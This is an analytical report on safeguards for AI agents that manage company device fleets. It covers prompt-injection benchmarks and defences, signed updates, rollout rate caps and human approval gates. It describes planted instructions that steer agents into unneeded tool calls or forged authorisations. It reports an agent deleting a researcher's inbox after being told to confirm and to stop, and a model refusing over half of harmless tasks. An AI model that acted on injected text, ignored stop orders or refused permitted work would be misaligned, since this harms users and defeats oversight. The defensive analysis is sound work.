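AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, gives an agent everyday banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in a simulated world and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent's tools return. It scores whether the agent completed the task and whether the attack succeeded. *Bounded Agents* (2026) repeated the AgentDojo test of Progent. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents to create MultiAgentDojo, and measured task completion on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. Jacob and colleagues adapted existing online shopping and software repair benchmarks and built their own calendar test. Millstone and colleagues used imitations of the ticketing systems Jira and ServiceNow.

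| Defence and test | Successful attacks, without and with the defence | Completed tasks, without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent on AgentDojo, *Bounded Agents* | 0% with Progent | During attacks, 59.7% in banking and 88.5% in office work with Progent |
| CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on AssetOpsBench |
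| Multi-CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo | 12.9% → 0.0% | 24.8 points lower on AssetOpsBench |
| Restricted types, online shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Restricted types, calendar scheduling | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Restricted types, software repair | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |
| External policy check, mock ticketing systems | 57.6% → 0.2% (rule violations) | 79.1% → 60.9% |

The tests and models differ between rows, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. Restricted types didn't reduce task success when the agent needed only a few numbers or a list of meeting times. Software repair depends on details in the bug report, and with restricted types the agent lost about a third of its successes. Troubleshooting a laptop is probably more like software repair than scheduling.

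More capable models lost less performance with CaMeL. The average loss on AssetOpsBench was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and multi-CaMeL added less than a point. Millstone and colleagues do not count some of the lost completions as real losses, because the undefended agents had broken a rule while completing those tasks. Their main measure, the share of tasks that agents completed both usefully and safely, rose by 21.8 points.

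Much simpler defences also score well on AgentDojo. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) examined one in which a model reads the task and removes irrelevant tools before the agent starts. Attacks succeeded in 6.5% of cases. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the defence and 67.1% without it. Shi and colleagues found that this kind of defence reduced task completion more, because removing a whole tool is a crude measure. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) enforced a similar restriction with seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Under attack, the fooled model attempted 2,095 calls to functions its task did not need, and the kernel blocked all of them.

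These results suggest that many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. For example, an agent asked to summarise messages has no reason to make a payment. In patching, however, legitimate and harmful actions often use the same tool and differ only in the version or the group of devices. Progent did less well on another benchmark, ASB, where 3.9% of attacks still succeeded. Most of those involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

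AgentDojo also doesn't include a device fleet, so its agents don't run scripts as SYSTEM, wait hours for a laptop to check in or decide how many thousands of machines to change. It counts a successful attack once, no matter how many people the attack harms. Millstone and colleagues' mock ticketing systems are closer to IT work, but their evaluation leaves out production controls on changes, which matter most for a patching agent.

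Strong models can also make the benchmark hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 resisted every MultiAgentDojo attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this may reflect the particular attacks in the test. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. An organisation would learn more from a test with its own runbooks and device groups.

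### Checks the management server cannot override

All these defences act before a command reaches the management server, so someone who controls the server can bypass them, as the attackers did with Kaseya's software. Protecting against this requires a check on the device that depends on something the server does not have.

One option is for the endpoint client to install only packages signed with a key that the company keeps off the management server. The signature lets the device confirm that the key holder approved exactly this file. An attacker on the server could still send a malicious package, but the endpoint client would reject it. The server must not be able to turn off this rule or replace the list of trusted keys, and updates to the endpoint client need the same check.

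Most companies cannot add such a rule themselves, because the vendor writes the endpoint client. Operating systems offer a partial substitute. On Windows, App Control for Business restricts a machine to software that a policy trusts. If the company signs that policy with its own key, an intruder on the management server cannot simply send a replacement. But the policy can name the management tool as a "managed installer", which makes Windows trust the programs that tool installs. This is convenient for administrators, but it removes much of the protection against a compromised server.

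A signature alone leaves other gaps. An old version with a security hole still has a valid signature, so an attacker can send it again. A thief who steals the only signing key can approve anything. The Update Framework, an open specification for distributing software, deals with both problems by dividing the signing among four roles:

- The root role lists the valid keys for every role and how many signatures each one needs.
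- The targets role approves packages by signing their sizes and hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.
- The snapshot role signs a list of the current versions of the approval files.
- The timestamp role frequently signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest.

A device starts with a trusted copy of the root file. To install an update, it fetches the newest timestamp, snapshot and approval files and checks their signatures. It rejects any file that has expired, is older than the one it last accepted or has too few signatures. It then downloads the package and compares its hash with the approved hash.

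The timestamp and snapshot keys usually stay on a server because they sign often. Someone who steals them can hide new updates from devices for a time, but cannot approve a malicious package. The company can keep the root and targets keys offline and give them to several people. If a package needs signatures from two of three key holders, a thief cannot approve one with a single stolen key. An agent can prepare a package for the key holders to sign, but it should never control enough keys to approve one.

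A wipe command needs no package, so package signatures don't protect against it. The endpoint client would have to require a signature on the command itself. The command should name the device and the action, expire soon, and carry a unique number so that nobody can use it twice. Someone who took over the management server could then neither repeat an old wipe command nor send it to another laptop.

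### Wrong policies, compromised executors and signed malware

The policy check enforces whatever policy it is given, so if staff approve a faulty update or let the pilot group grow to 40,000 machines, it will let the agent act on the mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantee depends on manually written policies being correct and complete. It also warns that hostile text could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver in Progent's current version detects such a change, but someone still has to reject it. In Shi and colleagues' main AgentDojo test, where the system approved every expansion automatically, 1.0% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion.

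A correct rule can also rely on false evidence. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hid risky tools from an agent until the system had recorded an authorisation. This blocked the injected calls to those tools in their tests, but the protection failed when planted text could forge the authorisation. Similarly, a fleet policy might allow a wider rollout once the pilot has succeeded. If a model reads logs to decide whether it has, an attacker can try to persuade the model with planted text. An ordinary program should count the successful installations instead, so that a compromised laptop can falsify only its own result.

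An intruder who takes over the executor gets its credential and can bypass the policy check. Millstone and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees. The executor should therefore be small enough to review thoroughly, and its account should have narrow rights. If it signs in to Intune with a user account whose role covers only the pilot group, the intruder can reach 800 machines directly instead of 80,000. Device-side signatures would also limit the intruder to software the company has approved.

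*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) supports using a second barrier. On one Windows machine, a planner, policy check, executor and auditor together reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3% to 7.7%, but much of the final drop came from the operating system's own restrictions. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

Malicious software with a valid signature, like the SolarWinds back door, passes every check described here because staff would approve it as a genuine update. Splitting the keys doesn't help if all the key holders sign the same infected file. The company can reduce this risk for its own packages by building each one from the same source code on two separate systems and signing it only if the results match. This detects tampering on one build system, but not malicious code in the source.

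Customers usually can't rebuild a vendor's commercial software in this way, so they have to rely on the limits that would have helped against the SolarWinds back door, such as restricted internet access and slower installation.

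## How many devices should one command reach, and how fast?

Installing updates more slowly helps even when nobody recognises a bad update in advance. Security engineers use "blast radius" to mean how many devices one command, error or stolen credential can harm, and how badly. A staged rollout reduces it by releasing a change to successively larger groups of devices, with a health check between groups. A rate cap limits how many devices a change can reach in an hour. Both measures also delay patches that devices may urgently need.

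### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its Falcon product, and about 8.5 million Windows devices crashed. CrowdStrike had approved the update, its customers had given Falcon the right to install it, and no attacker was involved. In the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it, the update reached an average of about 109,000 of those devices a minute. The crashes disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion, according to Channel Dive.

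CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the update as configuration data, specifically patterns that help Falcon's endpoint client recognise attacks. The update contained no program code. Such patterns could refer to 21 input values, but the client supplied only 20. Earlier patterns accepted anything in the 21st position, so the mismatch did no harm. One of the new patterns needed the missing value, and the client crashed when it tried to read that value. Part of the client runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole machine crashed too. That part also loads early in startup, which is why many machines crashed again whenever they restarted.

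CrowdStrike's checks had missed the error. The program that validated new patterns also assumed that the client would supply 21 values, and the automated tests accepted anything in the 21st position. Several earlier updates of the same type had worked on customers' machines. Releasing the update to a small group of real devices first would probably have exposed the fault within minutes, because the result would not have depended on the testers' assumptions.

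CrowdStrike already released new versions of the client in stages, starting with its own machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. It relied on the validator for pattern updates and did not stage them. A customer that tested each new client version on a pilot group would still have received the faulty patterns on all its machines at once. A company could repeat this mistake with an AI agent if it staged software updates but let the agent change a setting on the whole fleet in one step.

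After the outage, CrowdStrike added stages to the release of pattern updates. A new pattern now goes first to a limited test, called a canary, and then to successively wider groups, called rings. After each stage, CrowdStrike waits and collects data from the devices before it extends the release or rolls it back. Customers can also choose where and when they receive these updates. CrowdStrike also corrected the mismatch and changed the client so that it no longer reads past the end of its list of values.

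Microsoft has since begun requiring security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually, in rings, and to monitor the results (*The Windows Resiliency Initiative*, 2025). Vendors that cannot meet the requirements cannot be partners, a Microsoft executive says in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*.

Microsoft is also working with vendors to move security products out of the kernel, so that a faulty product is less likely to crash the machine. According to Channel Dive, this work is at an early stage and may be years from reaching customers. The drawback is that malware can interfere more easily with security software that runs outside the kernel.

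### Stages, halts and rollback

The hypothetical company with 80,000 computers could release an update in four stages:

| Stage | Devices added | Total reached | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 800 | 800 | 24 hours |
| Second | 4,000 | 4,800 | 24 hours |
| Third | 20,000 | 24,800 | 24 hours |
| Fourth | 55,200 | 80,000 | None |

The pilot group has to resemble the rest of the fleet. The IT department's own laptops are convenient but may lack the accounting program that the update breaks. If staff choose the group at random, and a fault affects a share p of all devices, the chance that at least one of n pilot devices shows it is

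1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A fault that affects 1% of machines is almost certain to appear in a pilot of 800 devices. A fault that affects 0.1%, or 80 machines in the fleet, has a 55% chance of appearing in the pilot and a more than 99% chance of appearing by the end of the second stage.

The rollout halts automatically when a health check fails. The check should count error messages and also compare the number of silent devices with the usual number for that time of day, because a crashed laptop cannot send an error message. CrowdStrike's count of connected devices normally varies by about 1% from week to week, which would be eight machines in this pilot group. The company running this pilot might therefore halt the rollout when 24 more devices than usual go silent, which is three times that variation. An ordinary program should do the counting and halting, and only a person should be able to resume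 the rollout.

Halting an update protects only the devices it has not yet reached. CrowdStrike withdrew its file in 78 minutes, but it took ten days, until 29 July, for about 99% of Windows clients to come back online. A machine that crashes during startup cannot fetch a corrected file in the normal way.

Microsoft responded with quick machine recovery, which it announced for the summer of 2025. The feature delivers fixes through the separate recovery system that Windows starts when it cannot boot. Microsoft turned it on by default for home computers, but administrators must enable it on business editions. Microsoft designed it for widespread outages and issues the fixes itself, so a company whose agent breaks its laptops with a bad script may have to repair them by hand.

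Rollback returns a device to its earlier state, so undoing a security patch also brings back the flaw it fixed. Staff should test rollback on a few pilot machines before the second stage, so that a failure affects only those machines.

### A bound on the damage

A rate cap gives a limit that does not depend on the kind of mistake or on the agent's behaviour. If N is the size of the fleet, r the cap in devices per hour and t the number of hours until someone stops the command, the number of affected devices D satisfies

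D ≤ min(N, r × t).

If an agent managing 80,000 devices is limited to changing 500 an hour, and a harmful command takes three hours to detect, the command can reach at most 1,500 devices before it is detected. Without the limit, it could reach the whole fleet in that time.

The bound holds only if the program that enforces the cap counts correctly:

- It must count a device when it sends the command, not when the device finishes. Otherwise an agent could queue commands for thousands of sleeping laptops.
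- A command to a group must count as every device in the group, including any that join later.
- All accounts must share one cap, or an attacker with four accounts could reach four times as many devices.
- The hour must be a rolling one. If the count restarts on the hour, three hours of activity can overlap four clock hours and reach 2,000 devices.

Even then, a script that spreads from one laptop to others by itself would escape the limit.

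The same cap makes a full patch take 80,000 ÷ 500 = 160 hours, almost a week. To finish within T hours, the company needs a cap of at least N/T. To keep the damage below D, it needs a cap of at most D/t. Both are possible only if

t ≤ D × T / N.

If the company wants to patch everything in 72 hours and risk no more than 1,500 devices, it has to stop a bad patch within 81 minutes. CrowdStrike's 78 minutes would only just have been fast enough. If an automatic halt reliably worked within 15 minutes, the company could raise the cap to 6,000 devices an hour and finish in about 13 hours, while still risking no more than 1,500 devices. Better health checks can therefore make patching faster without making it riskier, at least for faults that appear quickly, but they would not have caught the dormant SolarWinds back door.

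### The case for speed

A week is a long time to leave a serious flaw unpatched. Attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the security company Rapid7 reported in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026). *What 500,000 servers saw* (CrowdSec, 2026) covers 332 exploited flaws in internet-facing systems. Attackers used 36% of them within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. Published exploit code shortens the time further. CrowdStrike data in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) show that attackers used 91% of the exploited flaws with such code within 48 hours, the fastest after 35 minutes.

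Some attacks begin before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average time from a patch's release to exploitation at 63 days in 2018 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Faster patching cannot prevent an attack that began a week before the patch was released, but it can still protect organisations that the attackers have not reached.

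Most organisations patch much more slowly than any cap discussed here would force them to. They take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit, according to a Moody's report that Poireault (2026) summarises in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. The data date from February 2026, and the delay may have changed since. But if a company takes 87 days, a 160-hour rollout accounts for less than a tenth of the delay, so the company would gain more by deciding sooner which patches to install than by rolling them out faster.

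The alarming averages also cover only flaws that attackers did exploit, and these are rare. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google observed exploitation of just 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. But the number is growing, with 141 exploited flaws in those eight months and 127 in all of 2025. A company therefore needs a fast route for a small number of patches and can release the rest at an ordinary pace.

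In June, CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. The deadline depends on whether the system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. Agencies have three days to fix flaws with the most dangerous combination of these factors, according to Smith (2026) in *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*. Other deadlines are as long as 60 days, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

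In July 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate goes further and asks boards to accept more risk from bad patches, including brief failures of internet-facing services, so that patches can be applied quickly. It recommends automatic patching where a bad patch is unlikely enough or easy to roll back. This is a strong argument against a single low cap for everything, but the advice is mainly about services that anyone on the internet can reach. For other computers, it suggests that organisations assess which ones would benefit from timely patching. A company with 300 internet-facing servers could patch all of them within an hour under a cap of 500 devices, without sending the same update to 80,000 laptops at once.

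### Separate caps for separate actions

Wipes, scripts, isolation and patches need different caps because they differ in how much harm they do, how often staff need them and how easily staff can reverse them. The caps below are illustrative and assume the same fleet of 80,000 devices. They apply to everyone who uses the management system, people as well as agents, since the patching agent isn't allowed to wipe devices or run free-form scripts.

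| Action | Cap per hour | Most devices in three hours | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe | 10 | 30 | No, they have to rebuild the device and restore any backup |
| Script or runbook | 100 | 300 | Depends on what it changed |
| Isolation from the network | 50 | 150 | Yes, if the device can still receive the release command |
| Routine patch, after the pilot | 500 | 1,500 | Usually, but the flaw returns |
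| Urgent patch, after a shorter pilot | 3,500 | 10,500 | Usually, but the flaw returns |

The urgent cap would let the company finish patching less than a day after the pilot. Only a person should be able to select it, because an agent that could label its own patches as urgent would in effect set its own limit. When staff replace thousands of old laptops, they can list the serial numbers in advance and exempt only those machines from the wipe cap.

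An agent can exceed a cap that is set only in its instructions. The executor can enforce the cap by counting the agent's commands and refusing any above the limit, provided the agent lacks permission to edit the cap or reset the count. The management server should apply the cap too, because the executor doesn't check commands sent through the administrator's console, which the attackers reportedly used at Stryker.

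If attackers control that server, another system has to count the wipes. If endpoint clients accept a wipe only with a separate signature, the signing service can run on that other system and sign at most ten wipes an hour.

Isolation is the hardest action to cap, because delay can be as harmful as a mistake. Criminals who break into a network often hand their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. The median time to this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). A technician is unlikely to respond that quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts automated responses to security alerts if they are "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible", and isolating one laptop can meet all three conditions.

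Reversing an action does not always undo its effects. Staff can reconnect an isolated hospital computer with one command, but by then nurses may have gone an hour without being able to see test results on it. A cap of 50 devices an hour could still allow an agent to cut off every computer in an emergency department after a run of false alerts. A hospital would need a much lower cap for each ward and a list of devices that the agent can never isolate.

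The hospital could also make each isolation expire after 30 minutes unless a technician extends it. This limits the harm from a false alarm, but it reconnects an infected machine if nobody looks at the alert in time. The hospital might accept that risk for a bedside computer but not for a laptop in the finance office.

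## When does human approval stop a harmful action?

An approval gate holds an action until a second, authorised person accepts it. The gate can therefore stop a harmful command before it reaches any device, whereas a rate cap only limits how far the command spreads.

Human approval can stop a harmful action only if software outside the agent enforces the approval requirement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway and continued after the researcher told it to stop. Even an enforced requirement fails if the harmful action takes a route the requirement doesn't cover, or if the approver accepts the action.

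### Intune's Multi Admin Approval

Multi Admin Approval, which CISA recommended after the Stryker attack, is off until an organisation creates an access policy. Each policy covers one type of change and names a group of approvers. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* lists the types:

- scripts for Windows devices
- applications, including their assignment to devices
- wiping, retiring or deleting a device
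- configuration policies and compliance policies
- Intune roles, including their permissions and members
- device categories
- the access policies themselves

The list doesn't include scripts for Macs, and its only device actions are wipe, retire and delete. An agent with the right permissions could therefore restart or lock every laptop without a second person's approval.

No administrator can approve their own request, not even a Global Administrator. After approval, the requester has to return and complete the change. A request that makes no progress for three days expires. Intune doesn't notify approvers, so Microsoft suggests contacting them directly when a change is urgent.

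A program that wants to add a script follows the same procedure through Microsoft Graph, in four steps that Microsoft documents:

1. The program sends the script with a written justification. In Microsoft's example, the script is to run as SYSTEM.
2. Intune refuses with error 403, which usually means that a program lacks permission. Here the error also contains the label "ApprovalRequired" and a request code.
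3. A second administrator reads the request in the Intune console and approves or rejects it. The program can use the code to check the status, but no application can approve a request.
4. The program sends the script again, with the code in place of the justification, and Intune accepts it.

Assigning the script to a group of devices is also a protected action, so a deployment can need another approval. Microsoft tells programmers to resend the original request after approval, but doesn't explain what happens if the script has changed in the meantime. A company should test this by changing one line after approval and checking that Intune refuses the new version. If Intune accepts it, an agent, or someone who controls the agent, could get a harmless script approved and then send a different one.

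### The change of June 2026

Until June 2026, the approval requirement applied only to signed-in administrators. A program with an application identity, which is how automation usually connects, could upload a script or change an app without approval. Reinhard (2026), in *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls*, calls this "a real gap", because an attacker who took over such a program could bypass the requirement completely. A company that followed CISA's advice in March would still have let its agents make these changes without a second person's approval, even though its administrators needed it.

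Closing the gap took Microsoft several months. According to Patch My PC, which sells software that patches applications through Intune, a Microsoft change on 26 March unexpectedly blocked automated requests. Microsoft soon released a fix, but some customers still had the problem on 2 April. In early June Microsoft announced in its documentation that the gate would cover applications, then withdrew the announcement. The gate began covering applications in the week of 22 June.

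Human approval is required only where a company has created an access policy, and only for requests that change something. An agent doesn't need approval to read the inventory.

### Exclusions

Patching products stopped working under the new rule because they run without anyone present. Patch My PC tested this with a program that uploaded an application package to Intune. The upload succeeded, but Intune rejected the final step, which would have attached the new package to the application. The request never entered the approval queue because the program had not supplied a justification.

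Microsoft's remedy is an exclusion, which exempts a named application from one access policy once a second administrator approves it. When Patch My PC excluded its own product, the same kind of update went through. Patch My PC argues that a security feature that delays patching can itself become a risk. The company has a commercial interest in the exclusion, but the argument is sound for a product that installs hundreds of routine updates.

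Reinhard advises companies to keep the list of excluded apps short, because "every excluded app is a bypass". The hosted version of Patch My PC has the same application ID at every customer. If an attacker stole a credential that worked for all of them, as happened with ConnectWise's Cloud Backup, the attacker could bypass the second administrator's approval at each customer that had excluded the app.

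Excluding an AI agent from an approval policy removes more protection than excluding a conventional patching product, because the agent doesn't follow a fixed procedure. If a company excludes the agent from the policy on scripts, a planted instruction could lead it to run any script its permissions allow without a second person's approval. Excluding it only from the policy on applications is hardly safer, since an agent that can upload packages can run scripts too.

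A company that needs unattended patching can instead exempt only the executor from human approval, provided the executor's rights are narrow, and give the agent no direct access to Intune.

Anyone whose role lets them change an approval requirement can weaken it. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies CM0111* warns that putting the wrong accounts in the approver group can let through unauthorised scripts and applications. Microsoft's ban on approval by applications may not cover an agent that has its own user account or works through an administrator's browser, so the approver group should not include any account an agent can use.

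### How well approvers judge

The largest measurements of approval come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, up from the 93% reported in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more closely, although they can also reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

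Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to test how much attention people pay to permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Security researchers call this approval fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention as requests accumulate.

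The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an administrator with a real fleet. Anthropic also used the result to promote a competing method, an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if administrators caught three times as many of these commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied whether better information helps approvers. They divided 80 volunteers among four approval screens and gave each person 12 requests, half of them harmful. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a report and later asks to send the report. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can recognise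 the problem only if they know how the agent made the file.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
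| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers clearly made better decisions when the approval screen gave them more information. The benefit of reorganising the same facts is less certain, because the study is small and its estimate is compatible with no effect on harmful approvals. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers using either of the fuller screens approved 7 of 30 harmful requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of harmful requests overall. Half the requests they saw were harmful, and an administrator who rarely sees one has less reason to be suspicious.

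A fleet agent can create the same problem. Suppose it asks to retire every device on a list called "Not seen for 90 days". If it built the list from an inventory that had failed to update, the list could include 3,000 laptops in daily use. The approver would see a reasonable request and list name, and could find the error only by checking the list's source.

People also miss faults that produce no visible sign. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent. They readily noticed faulty output when it failed visibly, but often overlooked silent defects and remained confident. A bad deployment usually shows no visible sign of a fault when someone approves it, because nothing has gone wrong yet.

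### The cost of asking about everything

Suppose the hypothetical company with 80,000 computers requires a person to approve every action its agents propose, and this produces 400 requests a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 20 hours, the full eight-hour day of two and a half people. Each reviewer would reach 50 requests after two and a half hours, and Anthropic's testers caught only about one in 20 dangerous commands after the first 50 requests.

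The company's reviewers could decide the same 400 requests in less than two hours if they spent 16.3 seconds on each, the median for the shortest screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. But people who used that screen approved more than half of the harmful requests. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewers will see a harmful one about every 25 days, after they have learned from thousands of correct approvals that approving is safe.

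Users who receive too many prompts also find ways to avoid them. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program not to ask again about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a company should not treat a long run of approvals as evidence that an agent has earned an exclusion.

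Letting people set rules in advance may reduce the number of prompts they see without improving their decisions. Yan compared three systems in a study of 113 people with no professional software background. One group approved each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and the third wrote rules for four kinds of consequence, such as deleting something or spending money. Everyone supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

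The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group using them blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either of the other groups, and 20 percentage points fewer than the group that approved every action. For each kind of consequence, participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when the system asked. Administrators may judge their own systems better than these participants judged a simulation, but the result supports refusing some actions outright, as the patching agent's role does with wipes and free-form scripts, so that no one can approve them by mistake.

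### An AI that advises the approver

Microsoft's Change Review Agent is an AI adviser for Intune approval requests, but it covers only PowerShell scripts on Windows. It uses threat information from Defender, Entra's risk signals for the requester's account, and the history of similar requests to recommend approval, rejection or a closer look (labeled "Needs more info"). According to Microsoft's *Use the Change Review Agent*, the approver also sees a summary of the script and the factors behind the recommendation. Microsoft says that since April 2026 a preview has shown these recommendations in the list of approval requests.

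An administrator has to start the agent by hand, and Microsoft limits each run to ten requests. If all 400 daily requests were scripts, someone would have to start it 40 times.

Ben Whitmore of Patch My PC tested a preview version of a Security Copilot agent in Intune with a script that tried to delete items from the Windows system folder. Whitmore reports in MSEndpointMgr's *Security Copilot Agents in the Intune Admin Center* that the agent rated the request as medium risk and returned "Needs more info". After Whitmore approved the request and ran the agent again, it listed the same risk factors. ChatGPT identified the script as dangerous from its text alone. Whitmore concluded that the agent relied mainly on information about the account and past requests, and gave little weight to what the script would do.

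One person tested one script, and Microsoft may have improved the agent since. The agent also did not clear the script, since "Needs more info" signals that the approver should look closely. But Microsoft's promotional material claims that the agent can "detect destructive or compromised change requests in real time", and both this result and the need to start the agent by hand fall short of that claim.

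The adviser may be even less useful when another agent wrote the script. An agent that has sent hundreds of harmless scripts from a healthy account has a good history and a low identity risk, and neither would change on the day a planted log entry misled it. The justification adds no independent information, because the agent under review wrote it. If the adviser and that agent use the same model, they may also miss the same problems.

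Anthropic designed its automated reviewer to limit this dependence. The reviewer receives the user's request and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the data it has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not sway the reviewer towards a bad decision. In its tests, restoring them along with the data made the reviewer worse at catching excessive actions. The reviewer still missed 17% of 52 real cases of excessive action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

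Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily catch the dangerous commands that software misses. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automated reviewer allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people stopped only six of them, or 5%. They stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the software blocked. People and software tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because those looked less alarming. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89.0% that the software stopped alone.

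These testers did not see the automated reviewer's opinion. An approver who sees "Approve" beside a request may check it less carefully, a tendency known as automation bias. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary on their own screen could have this effect, but they have not yet tested this. A company could hide the Change Review Agent's recommendation until the approver has recorded a first decision. This takes longer, but it gives the company two separate judgements to compare. The company would have to save the recommendations itself, because Microsoft's logs leave out their details.

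### Which actions to gate

Designers of agents mostly agree that a person should review actions that are irreversible or potentially harmful. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, asks for approval before such actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. It first refuses forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person.

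An action needs approval if staff can't reverse it, if it affects a large part of the fleet, or if it changes rights or logs. Changes to rights and logs need approval even when they affect no device directly, because they can weaken every other limit or hide what happened. The table applies these criteria to requests at the hypothetical company.

| Request | Reason | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the update service on one pilot laptop | Reversible, one device | No approval |
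| Install an approved update on the 800 pilot machines | Usually reversible, 1% of the fleet | No approval |
| Isolate one laptop after a security alert | Reversible, and waiting could let an attack spread | No approval, within the cap |
| Extend an update to the next 4,000 machines | Large group | Approval |
| Add a runbook to the agent's list | Extends what the agent can do | Approval after staff test it |
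| Wipe a lost laptop | Irreversible | Approval, and only a person may ask |
| Change a role or an approver group | Changes rights | Approval, and only a person may ask |
| Delete security logs | Destroys evidence | Refusal |

If 380 of the 400 daily requests are repairs to single machines, reviewing only the other 20 takes one hour at three minutes each. The company could spend ten minutes on each instead, which would take three hours and 20 minutes, a sixth of the 20 hours needed to review all 400 at three minutes each. Requiring approval for a whole stage of a rollout, instead of each installation, also gives the approver something closer to a plan to judge.

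The actions that skip approval still need the policy check and the rate caps. Hossain and colleagues tested an automatic gate that tracked where each file came from and compared the agent's next action with the user's restrictions. Out of 120 harmful runs per model, the gate reduced the number that did damage from 52 to 6 with one small model and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The gate became less reliable when records were missing, which is a concern for a fleet where many laptops are offline. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending the cases it can't decide to a person, with a statement of what is missing.

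### What the approver needs to see

Reading a command often doesn't tell an approver what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. In Intune, an approver who opens a request sees its details and the requester's justification, which the agent writes when it is the requester.

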